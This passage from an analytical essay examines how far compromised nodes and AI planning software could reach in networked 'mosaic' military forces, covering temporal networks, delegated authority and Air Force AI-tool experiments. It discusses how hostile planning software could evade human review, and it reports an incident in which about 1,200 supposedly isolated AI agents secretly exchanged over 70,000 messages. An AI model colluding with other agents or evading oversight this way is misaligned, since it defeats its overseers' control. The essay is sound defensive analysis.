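Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar (2002), in *Connectivity and Inference Problems for Temporal Networks*, put this into mathematical form. They label each link with the time of the contact and call a path "time-respecting" if the times never decrease along it. They then ask which results about ordinary networks still hold for these paths.

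Menger's theorem holds on a fixed map but can fail when links are available only at certain times. For two nodes with no direct link, it states that the largest number of routes between them that share no relay equals the smallest number of relays an enemy must destroy to cut every route. *On Temporal Graph Exploration* (2015) notes that the number of separate routes can be smaller with time-respecting paths, which use links in chronological order. This can weaken a common safeguard, in which A sends two copies of an order to C by separate routes and C compares them to detect tampering. If an enemy would have to destroy two relays to separate A from C, a fixed map guarantees that two such routes exist. When the timing of links matters, every pair of routes may share a relay, and an enemy in control of that relay could alter both copies.

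Kempe and colleagues also show that finding separate routes is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large network. A computer could still try every possibility in a force of 21 nodes. The greater difficulty for an assessor is that the calculation needs the contact times, which nobody knows before deployment.

Finding out whether any path exists at all is much easier. *Unfolding accessibility provides a macroscopic approach to temporal networks* (Lentz, Selhorst and Sokolov, 2012) extends the matrix arithmetic that static estimates use. Its method uses a separate table of links for each moment, M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and so on, instead of a single table. It adds a 1 to each diagonal entry of every table, so that a node can keep a message until a later link opens, and then multiplies the tables in order of time. For two moments, the result includes the links in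 M<sub>1</sub>, the links in M<sub>2</sub>, and the routes M<sub>1</sub>M<sub>2</sub> that use an early link and then a late one. It leaves out M<sub>2</sub>M<sub>1</sub>, the routes that would need a late link followed by an early one. Multiplying a combined map by itself would include both sets of routes.

Lentz and colleagues use this to measure how far a combined map can be trusted. Their "causal fidelity" is the number of pairs of nodes that time-respecting paths connect, divided by the number that the combined map connects. In the example with three controllers, the combined map connects A to B, B to C and A to C. Time-respecting paths connect only two of these three pairs with the original hours, so the fidelity is 2/3, but they connect all three with the hours swapped, which raises it to 1.

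They calculated the fidelity for three real networks. The last column is its reciprocal, the factor by which the combined map overstates the connections. *Modelling control strategies against Classical Swine Fever* (2021), a study of pig trading in Ecuador, calls this factor the causal error.

| Network | Nodes | Period | Causal fidelity | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face contacts at a conference | 113 | 3 days | 0.99 | 1.01 times |
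| Pig trade between German farms | 89,745 | 455 days | 0.72 | 1.4 times |
| Contacts between prostitutes and clients | 16,730 | 6 years | 0.38 | 2.6 times |

None of these networks is military, and the results vary widely among them. A force with frequent contacts might resemble the conference, where nearly every connection on the combined map was real. Heavy jamming would leave fewer and shorter contacts, and a combined map might then overstate the force's connections much more.

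More detailed records do not fully solve the problem. *Causality-Driven Slow-Down and Speed-Up of Diffusion in Non-Markovian Temporal Networks* (2013) describes two four-node networks in which each link occurs equally often in both, so their combined maps are the same. The networks still allow different paths because the contacts happen in a different order.

Causal fidelity cannot exceed 1, because every time-respecting path also appears on the combined map. A combined map is therefore safer than a snapshot for an assessor who wants an upper limit. It can overstate a node's reach, but it never understates that reach if it includes every link that will exist. That condition is hard to meet with software like STITCHES, which can create links after the assessor has finished the map.

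The calculation also assumes that a node can hold a message for as long as necessary. This is reasonable for malware, which can sit on a computer for weeks, but the reported position of a moving vehicle may be useless after a few minutes. With the hours swapped, A could pass malware to C through B, but a target report that took the same path might arrive too late to be useful.

### Shared services

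Most of these changes make individual units less important, which is the resilience that the Mitchell Institute and other supporters of kill webs want. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *A Games-in-Games Approach to Mosaic Command and Control Design*, share that aim but warn that connecting networks gives attacks more ways to spread between them.

A simulation of ground and air vehicles supports the claim that these networks are resilient. The vehicles stayed connected despite a jammer, and the network recovered soon after a six-step spoofing attack that began at step 35. The simulation measured only whether the vehicles remained connected, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could use those connections to spread.

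A force that recombines easily also relies on services that many units share, such as translation, data storage and routing. If the example force adds a translation service that lets any controller use any sensor, while each controller keeps its own shooters, it can form 72 chains. Losing a sensor leaves 60 of them, but losing the translation service leaves only 24, because each controller can then use only its own two sensors.

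Compromise would do more damage than loss. A compromised translation service could alter the reports that travel between cells and so send false targets to all three controllers, which together direct all 12 shooters. A compromised sensor could also mislead all three, but each controller could check that sensor's reports against those of the five others. If the translation service is compromised, a controller can rely only on the two sensors that report to it directly.

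Reusing translations creates a similar concentration inside STITCHES. The tool needs about as many conversions as there are systems, so many connections depend on the same conversion. If somebody changed the 17 in Fortunato's example to another number, every translation that passed between the tracker's clock and the sensor's would be wrong. STITCHES has some protection. It generates different software for each combination, which makes it harder to attack them all in the same way, and it discards messages that fail its automatic checks. A false position that looks plausible could still pass those checks.

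Other projects concentrate dependencies more openly. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has designed a Single Information Environment to which each system connects through one interface. A month-long trial in July 2024 used it to link Royal Navy, Army and Royal Air Force systems with industry drones. Dstl expects the design to cut the time for integrating a system to hours or days, partly because engineers no longer have to connect each pair of systems separately. But a fault or an intruder in the shared part could affect every system that uses it. MINC would concentrate dependencies in a similar way for routing, because DARPA planned to control many different networks through a single overlay.

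Some shared services lie outside the armed forces. Garstka's war games showed that well-protected weapons and networks could depend on poorly protected contractors and civilian infrastructure. According to one estimate reported by Breaking Defense, military bases get 99 per cent of their electricity from commercial utilities. Backup generators eventually run out of fuel, so two units with no link on any military map could lose power together.

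Shared services are easier to assess in advance than the links between individual units because there are fewer of them and many exist before the force deploys. An assessor may not know which controller will use which sensor at 10:30, but can count all 12 shooters as exposed to a hostile translation service from the start.

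## How the authority to task changes during an operation

A shooter that loses its sensor or usual relay may still take orders from the same controller. In a mosaic force the controller could change too, sometimes without anyone planning it. Under one American proposal, from CSBA, units would answer to whichever commander can still contact them. Under another, from DARPA, commanders would borrow units from other organisations through a kind of online marketplace.

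### Command that follows the radio links

Armed forces usually decide who should command whom and then build a communications network to match. Clark and colleagues partly blame this practice for the Pentagon's network problems, because a network that supports one command structure everywhere, even under attack, may be impossible to build or afford. They propose the reverse, which they call context-centric command, control and communications. Command relationships would follow "communications availability", so commanders would direct the units they could reach. Software would adjust the network, trading off bandwidth, range and delay, and would leave out units that were too hard to reach or not needed for the task.

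In the example force, shooters 1 to 4 start under controller A, 5 to 8 under B and 9 to 12 under C. At 10:40 enemy jamming cuts shooters 7 and 8 off from B, though A can still reach them. The jamming also cuts shooters 10, 11 and 12 off from all three controllers, but they can still communicate with one another by short-range radio.

The matching software finds which units can still communicate and divides the force into cells, each with one commander and working internal links. It also tries to keep closely related tasks in the same cell, since commanders who cannot talk reliably might set conflicting priorities. In this case, shooters 7 and 8 join A, which now has six shooters. B keeps two and C keeps one. The senior crew member on shooter 10 takes command of shooters 11 and 12.

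That crew member may be very junior and have no planning staff, which Clark and colleagues see as a weakness in how the US military delegates decisions today. They propose giving each cell its own copy of the matching software. Units would carry out their tasks without further instructions, using their own sensors and predictive models to estimate what the other cells were doing. The cells would exchange data whenever a link allowed it.

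A static estimate made that morning would have given A a command reach of 4 shooters and shooter 10 a reach of 0. By 10:45, A can command 6 shooters, and shooter 10 can command 2 others besides using its own weapons. The second change is harder to foresee, because an assessor who had classed shooter 10 as a node that only takes orders would have had little reason to examine it as a possible source of hostile ones.

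In CSBA's process, the software shows the commander which forces are in contact, and the commander chooses the pool from among them. This is a human check, but the commander who chooses is also the one gaining the units. B has lost contact with shooters 7 and 8 and may not know that A has taken them.

In *DoD’s JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt want subordinate commanders to work this way all the time, not only after losing touch with headquarters. They expect networks to organise themselves around the commanders who can connect with the most units needed for the force's missions. When contact returns, commanders would tell one another and headquarters what they had seen and done. Clark and Patt do not settle whether shooters 7 and 8 would then go back to B. If the shooters stayed with A, each round of jamming would move the force further from the assignments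 in the estimate.

If command follows working links, an enemy who can jam those links can influence who commands whom. An enemy who had secretly taken over A could jam B and C and leave A's links alone, and the software might then move more shooters to A because it seemed to be the best-connected controller. Clark and colleagues want the software to keep each commander's force to a manageable size, which would limit the damage. An assessor could use that limit only if somebody set a number for "manageable" and the software enforced it.

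### Borrowing units from other organisations

Even when a commander can reach every unit under his control, the unit best placed to help may belong to somebody else. *ACK*, DARPA's summary of its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs program, describes software that helps mission commanders task and retask units "within and across organizational boundaries". A commander might combine a Navy sensor with an Army missile battery, or use a satellite or a cyber unit.

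The software borrows methods from e-commerce. A commander acts as the customer and sends a request. Units that could meet it act as suppliers and reply with offers, which the software helps the commander compare. At a conference in June 2020, Tim Grayson, the DARPA office director quoted earlier on STITCHES, said that an available unit "raises its hand". C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, reported that an offer could also include the unit's spare bandwidth.

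DARPA combines these methods with what it calls a "Virtual Liaison". Armed forces have long sent liaison officers to one another's headquarters to explain what their own units need and can do. DARPA's version is software that stands in for a much larger "Capability Marketplace". DARPA was still working out the language for bids and offers, how many customers and suppliers the marketplace could handle, and how far ahead it could plan.

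The program summary lists three obstacles. Commanders know little about what units in other domains can do or how much capacity they have, and they need a quick way to compare very different combinations. The third obstacle, which matters most for command reach, is that each domain has "its own set of authorities and missions", so it is hard to judge what would be lost by diverting a unit to help someone else.

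DARPA treats this mainly as a problem of valuation. If a submarine is busy with another mission, the software could weigh the loss from diverting it against the benefit of the new task. That comparison does not show whether the submarine's captain is allowed to accept the task. If he lacks the authority, the submarine is unavailable however large the benefit, and the software needs that information before it includes the submarine among the options.

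### Offers that hide their dependencies

ACK lets suppliers offer an effect, such as disabling a radar, without revealing how they would achieve it. Grayson described the customer's attitude as "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care." DARPA designed ACK this way to protect sensitive weapons and intelligence sources. Without that protection, units might stay out of the marketplace, and an enemy who took over a customer's computer would learn more from it.

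Anyone estimating a customer's blast radius needs to know which sensors its suppliers will use. Suppose controller A, the customer, wants two independent ways to stop an incoming aircraft and accepts one offer from B and another from C. If B and C both plan to aim with data from the same sensor, an enemy who controls that sensor could make both attacks miss, and A could not tell this from the offers. A would have been safer if one offer had listed its sensors and the other had used different ones.

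Missions can also depend on systems outside the marketplace. ACK deliberately does not plan the flight path that a jet or missile needs after its owner accepts a task. A separate DARPA program, Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE), uses AI to plan a clear route. A compromised route planner could therefore delay or redirect missions that several customers had arranged separately.

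Each supplier knows which sensors and services it plans to use, so an assessor with access to every supplier's plans could work out the dependencies. But the most sensitive units would be the least willing to share their plans, and the plans might not exist until a request arrived.

### The 2020 demonstration and BAE's contracts

DARPA advertised the program to contractors in July 2018. BAE Systems won a software contract worth about $3.1 million in December 2019. The software was used in the Air Force exercise mentioned earlier, which ran from August 31 to September 4, 2020, as part of the service's Advanced Battle Management System project.

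According to DARPA, the ACK software analysed thousands of options in the cruise-missile scenario before making its recommendation to an air commander. The recommendation included a command-and-control "play" for directing the units. After the commander selected the play, ACK sent it to an emergency-response application and a ground-based fire-control system. Automated messages then travelled over Link 16, a military data link, to launch fighters and intercept the missiles.

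DARPA's account mentions one human decision between the recommendation and the launch. It does not mention anyone else agreeing to lend the fighters, although they may already have been under the commander's direction. The account covers only one scenario, which shows that software could turn a commander's choice into orders for several systems, but not how the owners of borrowed units would react if they had other plans.

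BAE received a second contract, worth $6.5 million, in September 2021. Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* describes the program the company had built by then with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software, the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service. During a live exercise, the program tracked planned tasks and suggested ways to fit in new ones. It could add each new target to a plan with hundreds of missions in a fraction of a second. The second phase was meant to handle larger operations and weigh the costs and benefits of using each unit. A full-scale, realistic demonstration was still a later goal.

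### What accepting an offer transfers

In a commercial marketplace, accepting an offer creates a contract. It is less clear what acceptance would create between military units, and the answer determines how much a compromised customer could do. The U.S. Air Force's 2025 doctrine allows at least four answers.

| What the customer receives | Who has to agree | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
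| Operational control | A commander who holds it and may delegate it | Organise and employ the unit and set its objectives |
| Tactical control | A commander who holds it and may delegate it | Direct the unit's movements for the assigned task |
| Support | A superior with authority over both sides | Ask for help while the unit stays under its own commander |
| Authority to redirect missions | The air component commander, who leads the air forces in a joint operation | Move aircraft already made available to more urgent tasks |

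Accepting an offer in the software could not by itself transfer either kind of control. Only commanders can delegate control, so a commander would have to approve the transfer, either case by case or in an earlier order. The doctrine also allows commanders to delegate authorities that fit neither category. For example, an order could let any controller in an operation task any shooter in the pool, but only for air defence. An assessor would need to read that order, because the marketplace software would show only who had used the authority.

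The authority to redirect missions probably fits the 2020 demonstration best. A mission commander leads aircraft from several units without commanding those units, and acts on the air component commander's authority. Mission commanders on the ground or in the air may receive authority to send sorties to more urgent targets, provided that everyone whose plans are affected is told. If the fighters in the demonstration were already available for such tasks, no unit changed commander, and the mission commander used authority that a superior had delegated in advance.

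Borrowing from another service would look more like support. A combatant commander, who leads all American forces in a region or for a particular function, can set up support between the service components in his command. When the two sides belong to different combatant commands, the Secretary of Defense specifies the relationship. Support also fits ACK's design, because the supplier keeps its unit and decides how to produce the effect.

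The supplier may have less freedom to switch tasks than the marketplace requires. Air University's *Command Relationships in JADO* summarises a 2025 thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado, who argues that under current doctrine a supporting commander cannot rearrange his priorities across different lines of operation. Corrado wants supporting commanders to have that power, because operations under jamming will need quick changes. Until they have it, a supplier who abandoned one task to bid for another might be exceeding his authority.

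In the example force, suppose A can request shots from any of B's and C's shooters. If B and C check each request and can refuse it, a compromised A still commands only its own four shooters. If software accepts the requests automatically, A's request causes the order and its command reach is 12. The formal relationship could be support in both cases, so an assessor would learn more from finding out who can refuse a request, and whether they have time to, than from the name of the relationship.

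### Authority that commanders delegate in advance

Jamming makes case-by-case consent difficult, so American officers have looked for ways to give consent in advance, an idea that predates the software. The Mitchell Institute paper by Major Galey describes how airborne controllers in Vietnam sent available strike aircraft to targets as they appeared. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews on two kinds of control aircraft often switched sorties between supporting ground troops and attacking forces further back. Pilots took new tasks in flight, but planners had decided before the operation which controllers could assign them.

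The Air Force now wants to delegate more widely. Under what it calls distributed control, the air component commander gives subordinate commanders, sometimes down to wing level, the authority to plan and run operations. The service calls the temporary delegations described earlier "conditions-based authorities". It warns that subordinates may exceed their authority if they are given too little, and that operations may become chaotic if they are given too much.

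Delegation has limits in both law and practice. The Air Force lets subordinates use their own judgement to carry out a commander's intent, but only within that commander's legal authority, according to Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars, Air Force boss says* (2023). The crew of shooter 10 therefore could not gain powers over 11 and 12 that C never had. As of January 2025, the Air Force still preferred to run operations from a central headquarters and used distributed control only under particular conditions. Galey wrote in July 2026 that these principles remained "under-realized in practice".

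According to a footnote in the doctrine, no mechanisms yet exist to prevent officers from misunderstanding the authority they have received. The suggested remedies include regular reviews and having subordinates repeat their orders back to the commander. These could catch an honest mistake, but they would do less about a compromised controller that interpreted its limits correctly and falsely reported that the conditions for exceeding them had been met.

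Major Candace Valentine, a Marine Corps lawyer, has proposed a form of conditional authority in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025), in which headquarters approves certain powers in advance and they "spring into effect" when a unit becomes isolated. Her example is a captain in charge of a small missile base on a Japanese island who has had no contact with his superiors for two days, while a fishing boat offshore jams his radios and armed aircraft are overhead. She compares her proposal with the planned responses that navies already use, and says the Marine Corps lacks doctrine for delegating such authorities to these bases.

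She considers the objections that junior officers lack the experience, that separate units will act inconsistently, and that one unit might start a wider war. Her answer to all three relies on the conditions that headquarters can set while it still has contact. She adds that isolated units without any approved powers would have to improvise. She also argues that the risk of escalation already exists because units may act in self-defence.

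Springing authorities are easier to assess than cells formed by software because somebody has to write them down before the unit deploys. If a plan let shooter 10 command 11 and 12 after losing contact with C, the assessor could add those two shooters to 10's possible reach. The assessor should count the authority as active, however unlikely isolation seems, since an enemy can cause isolation by jamming. An enemy who knew the exact conditions that trigger the authority could try to bring them all about. Valentine suggests that the Pentagon consider declassifying some of these conditions to deter provocation. That might work, but it would also tell an enemy which conditions to imitate.

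Official guidance on these questions is still changing. The Joint Staff's 2016 paper on authorities covered how to delegate and communicate them, and a National Defense University reading list includes a third edition dated May 2026.

### Momentary and cumulative reach

Even a strict limit on how many shooters each controller may command leaves a further problem. Return the example force to its original assignments and suppose that the software never gives a controller more than four shooters. Every 30 minutes, two shooters leave A and two others join it. One possible morning looks like this:

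| Time | Shooters under A | Shooters under B | Shooters under C | Number A commands now | Number A has commanded since 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 10:30 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 11:00 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 11:30 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 11, 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 12:00 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 12 |

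At any moment, each controller has authority over four shooters, which matches the static estimate. By noon, after four rounds of reassignment, A has had authority over all 12 shooters, and B and C have each had authority over eight.

The two right-hand columns measure different kinds of reach. Let S<sub>A</sub>(t) be the set of shooters that would act on A's orders at time t. A's momentary reach is the size of this set, which is the quantity R from the first section for the configuration at time t. A's cumulative reach over a period is the number of different shooters that belong to the set at some point during the period. It is at least the largest momentary reach in the period and at most the number of shooters in the force.

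If A starts with 4 shooters and gains 2 in each round, its cumulative reach after n rounds is at most 4 + 2n, up to a maximum of 12. It could be much less. If shooters 1 and 2 kept changing places with 5 and 6, A's cumulative reach would stay at 6 however many rounds followed. To calculate cumulative reach exactly, an assessor therefore needs to know which shooters moved, as well as the limit on momentary reach and the number of swaps.

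Momentary reach matters most when a hostile controller needs many shooters at once, for example to overwhelm a target's defences, while cumulative reach matters when the controller can do harm with a few shooters at a time. If A were compromised, it could order each pair to waste its missiles before the pair moved on, and every launcher in the force could be empty by 12:30.

The distinction weakens if orders remain in force after a shooter changes commander. At each round, A could order the shooters under it to fire at a false target at 12:15. Clark and colleagues expect units to carry on autonomously after receiving a task, so shooter 1 might still hold A's order after moving to B. All 12 would then fire together, even though A never commanded more than four at a time. A rule that cancelled a shooter's old tasks when it changed commander, unless the new commander confirmed them, would prevent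 this. Without such a rule, an assessor cannot assume that at most four shooters could carry out A's orders at once.

The period also has to match how long a compromise could last. If an enemy took over A at 10:00 and the operators removed A at 11:15, A's cumulative reach would be 8. Faster reassignment would leave the operators less time to respond, because four rounds take two hours at one every 30 minutes but only 20 minutes at one every five minutes. BAE's software could already fit a new target into a plan in a fraction of a second, so the pace would depend more on how quickly units could move and communicate, and on how long commanders took to approve each change.

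## The matching software as a node

In a mosaic force, the matching software that decides which shooters move between controllers is itself part of the network, and it runs on computers that an enemy could take over. On a chart of command relationships, its command reach would be zero, because only commanders hold tasking authority. Its real reach depends on what happens between a commander's request and the order a unit receives.

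### From request to order

Clark and colleagues describe this process as a loop that begins and ends with a person. Suppose that in the example force, one copy of the software serves all three controllers, and the commander at controller A has a mission to plan.

1. The commander writes task orders. Each states what to do, where and when, how important it is and how much risk is acceptable. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
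2. The software lists the units in contact, keeping the number manageable for one person. The commander chooses the pool from this list.
3. The software asks each unit in the pool what it could contribute. A unit's "bid" reflects such things as its distance, speed, condition and chance of success.
4. Starting with the most important task, the software matches units to tasks and uses models to predict the results. It then proposes one or more courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, each with its own units, tactics and movements.
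5. The commander and any staff check the plans against the strategy and pick one. If none fits, the commander changes the task orders and runs the software again.
6. Orders go out to the chosen units. They report back when they finish, or when something the commander asked about happens, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

Clark and colleagues compare the bidding to a ride-sharing app, which assigns a trip to the driver with a suitable car who can arrive soonest. DARPA's ACK marketplace uses similar requests and offers.

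The commander in this loop chooses units for the pool and then a plan, each from a list the software compiles. A unit missing from the first list cannot join the pool, and the commander never sees a plan the software has discarded. Clark and colleagues expect people to send the orders at first and the software to send them later. Even a plan the commander had properly checked would then pass through the software again on its way to the units.

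### Reach by type of node

Suppose the shooters act on any order from the matching software and cannot independently check what the commander approved. The table gives the command reach of each type of node, first under the fixed assignments and then across all 531,441 ways of dividing the 12 shooters among the three controllers.

| Compromised node | Reach under fixed assignments | Average over all assignments | Largest in any assignment |
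|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shooter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Matching software | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The sensor's reach is zero if, as assumed earlier, controllers check its reports before acting on them. The shooter's reach is zero if only controllers give orders. If a shooter isolated by jamming is allowed to take command of others, as shooter 10 did earlier, its reach could in principle extend to the 11 other shooters.

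Reassignment matters most for the controller, whose static estimate of 4 equals the average but is wrong in most individual configurations, sometimes by a factor of three. It hardly matters for the matching software, because moving shooter 5 from B to A changes whose name is on its orders but not which program sends them.

An assessor can therefore work out the software's reach before the force deploys, without predicting any assignments. The software reaches the whole force. Knowing this helps planners decide where to focus their effort, because protecting the software protects all 12 shooters in every configuration, while the benefit of protecting controller A depends on the hour.

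### Separate copies

The table is based on a single copy of the software, whereas CSBA's proposal would give each cell its own. If controllers A, B and C each had a copy that could task only that controller's shooters, a compromised copy at A would reach 4 shooters under the fixed assignments. Its reach would change whenever A's did, so the assessor would again have to predict assignments.

Separate copies help only if the enemy has to compromise each one individually. Three copies of one program share its faults, and an attacker who could tamper with an update before its release might compromise all of them. A compromised copy could also send the other two misleading data through the exchanges between cells, even if it had no right to task their shooters.

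An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how assumed isolation can fail. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were meant to be unable to communicate with one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They did so through a shared service that they needed for ordinary work and that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. The investigators warn that their data missed some of the communication. Because this was a company's test system and not a military network, the incident does not show how likely copies of matching software would be to influence one another. But a map that showed the agents as unconnected would have been wrong, and an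 assessor who relies on copies being separate would need to check every service they share.

### Reassignment that a node can influence

A node's assignment can change through no action of its own. If a ship carrying controller B sails out of radio range, the software may give B's shooters to A, whatever A has reported. Other changes depend partly on information from the node itself. In the loop above, units report their own position, condition and abilities, and the software needs information on which units each controller can contact. A compromised node could therefore affect its own assignment by reporting false information about itself.

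The two cases require different calculations. If *x* is the information that node *i* supplies, *z* is everything else that affects the assignment, and *f* is the rule the software follows, then the configuration is *g* = *f*(*x*, *z*). Typical reach is the average of R(*i*, *g*) over the likely values of *z* when *x* is true. It is a reasonable guide for a node that cannot influence its assignment. For a node that can, the assessor needs the largest value of R over every *x* it could send.

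In the example force, suppose each shooter is equally likely to go to any of the three controllers. Controller A then has 4 shooters on average, and has 8 or more in 9,969 of the 531,441 possible assignments, or about 1.9 per cent. Planners might accept a risk that small, but the figure assumes that assignments are random. If A's own reports can bring about such an assignment, an enemy who controls A can choose it, and the percentage no longer measures the risk.

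Averaging across controllers is no better. The three controllers' shooters add up to 12 however the software divides the force, so the average is 4 whether each controller has 4 shooters or A has all 12.

The worst case may be smaller than the whole force. If A can contact only 9 shooters and the software never assigns a shooter to a controller that cannot contact it, false reports about A's condition or workload could raise A's reach to 9 at most. That limit holds only if the software learns which shooters A can contact from a source other than A, such as the shooters. Even then, the enemy might use jamming to change which controllers and shooters can contact each other. The calculation therefore has to include everything the same enemy could affect, which may go well beyond the compromised node's reports.

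Researchers at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, propose giving command to the node with the most connections among those that a qualified human operates. Jamming can change the number of connections, which may also depend on what nodes report, but a headquarters can decide before deployment which posts have a qualified person in them. Under this rule, a small drone with no crew could never take command, however well connected it seemed.

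The same researchers point out that an enemy could influence the software without controlling any node. If the software learned from past operations without supervision, the enemy could use feints and probes to make bad plans look successful, and the software would keep recommending them. Nobody would find a compromised machine. Typical reach would be misleading here too, because the enemy would have helped shape the process that produced the assignments.

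### What the commander can check

A commander who rejects hostile plans would limit what compromised software could do, at least while people still send the orders. How well this works depends on what the commander sees. The planners in CSBA's wargames approved most of the software's plans, which they called "85 percent solutions", and spent their time adjusting details. This is efficient when the software is trustworthy, but it means the planners start from the software's plan.

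The players looked harder at unusual combinations of units. They asked to see how each group would move and fight, what communications it would need, and how much each unit contributed. With this information, a commander might notice that a plan sent four shooters where one would do. But the matching software would have to produce the explanation, and compromised software could produce a misleading one. The software's explanations are therefore much less useful for finding sabotage than for finding accidental errors.

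A strange plan isn't a dependable warning either. Clark and colleagues want the software to suggest plans that a human staff wouldn't normally consider, because the enemy won't expect them, and they accept that some may have a lower chance of success on paper. A commander trained to be open to odd plans would have more trouble telling a clever one from a hostile one.

Players in the wargames also built trust in the software by changing their inputs, such as the enemy's strength or the preference for uncrewed units, and watching how the plans changed. This only tests whether the software responds sensibly during those trials. A program under an enemy's control could pass every trial and misbehave later.

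Review also takes time, and units can move, lose contact or be destroyed while a commander compares plans, so commanders have a reason to decide quickly. Clark and colleagues expect the need for review to limit how many tasks and units one commander can manage. This limit applies to each commander separately. Three commanders with four shooters each are well within any sensible span of control, but the software that serves all three reaches 12 shooters.

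Clark was more pessimistic about review in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021). He expected that existing staffs could not review the growing range of possible plans fast enough and would fall back on doctrine or habit. He wanted software to assess each plan's likelihood of success and its effect on the enemy's options. This would make a long list of plans usable, but the software would also do much of the judging that the commander's approval is supposed to provide.

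### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has since tested AI planning tools with real battle managers in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. In the second experiment, in 2025, staff using traditional methods wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a general said that not all of the AI's plans would work.

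According to the U.S. Air Force, the tools were about as accurate as the human planners. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to read one company's output. If software showed a commander three plans out of 300, as CSBA's version might, the commander would judge 1 per cent of the plans and rely on the software to reject the rest.

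The Air Force also reported that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. One change can therefore affect a great many plans at once, and an enemy with access to the algorithm could make a harmful one.

The third experiment, in the autumn of 2025, brought in operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account by Henley, reports that human planners took about 19 minutes to produce a set of plans, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met the same standard. One initially sceptical lieutenant described some of the results as "about 80% solutions" and said that they had increased her trust.

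The conditions of the comparison somewhat favoured the tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Everybody worked from about 20 pages of unclassified material, which approximated the classified data that operators normally use. The company with the best tool had prepared all of it for its software beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

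The 48 per cent figure may matter more for command reach than the 97 per cent figure. It measures how well people wrote plans, and recognising a bad plan is usually easier than writing a good one. But an operator who did not know enough about electronic warfare to plan with it would also struggle to spot the faults in someone else's plan. Operators might do better on classified networks with data they know.

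The published accounts describe no trial in which one of the tools was hostile. They count a plan as good if it would work, but a plan can work and still serve the wrong purpose, for example by using A's four shooters against a minor target just before a major attack. High viability scores therefore give little information about whether operators would reject such a plan. They might even make rejection less likely, because a reviewer who has found almost nothing wrong for weeks has less reason to keep looking.

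### Several tools in one chain

In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in a larger experiment called MASH, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. The first recommended possible actions against a target. The second ranked the units or weapons best suited to each action, and the third added the support each pairing would need and turned the result into courses of action. Different companies had built the tools, and an Air Force Research Laboratory program called the orchestrator passed data among them.

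A battle manager who looked only at the finished plan would not see which actions the first service had left out, or which units the second had ranked too low to use. Splitting the work among companies reduces how much any one of them controls. But the orchestrator handles the data whichever companies' tools are plugged in, so its reach would stay the same if those tools changed. For an assessor, it therefore resembles the matching software in the example force.

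The government owns the orchestrator, so the Air Force can replace a supplier without rebuilding the whole system, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Government ownership should also make the program easier to inspect before it moves to the classified networks where the Air Force intends to use successful tools.

One captain in MASH said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. The results are preliminary; the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared.

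Slow tasking limits how quickly a hostile program can do damage, though nobody designed it as a safeguard, and a speed-up of that size would weaken this limit. In the example force, suppose each tasking uses two shooters, so each controller needs two taskings to commit all four of its shooters. At the old pace, three controllers who trusted a hostile program would take nearly two hours to send all 12 shooters on its plans. At the new pace they would take about 20 minutes. Operators who might have noticed something wrong after the first hour would then have no shooters left to hold back.

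MASH kept more than one person in the process. Ohlund said that an air battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon, and instead prepares options for a general who does. Two people would then have to miss a hostile plan before it became an order. Their checks would not be fully independent, because the general would choose from options the battle manager had prepared with the software's help. A second reviewer with a different source of information would add more protection than a more senior one with the same information.

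### Software that sets its own tasks

Clark and colleagues distinguish software that plans tasks a commander has given it from software that decides on the tasks itself. They call the first kind "narrow" AI because it predicts the results of operations that the commander's task orders define. They call the second kind general AI, and their example is a system that determines what needs doing, writes its own task orders and then approves the plan. Their proposal uses only narrow AI.

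Whether the software only plans tasks or also writes and approves them affects what a compromised program could do unnoticed. If it only plans, it has to fit any hostile purpose into a plan for a task that somebody actually ordered, and the commander can compare the plan with the order. If it also writes and approves the tasks, the commander has no independent order to check the plan against. The distinction has less effect on the number of shooters at risk, because a program that only plans already reaches all 12 if units obey whatever the software sends.

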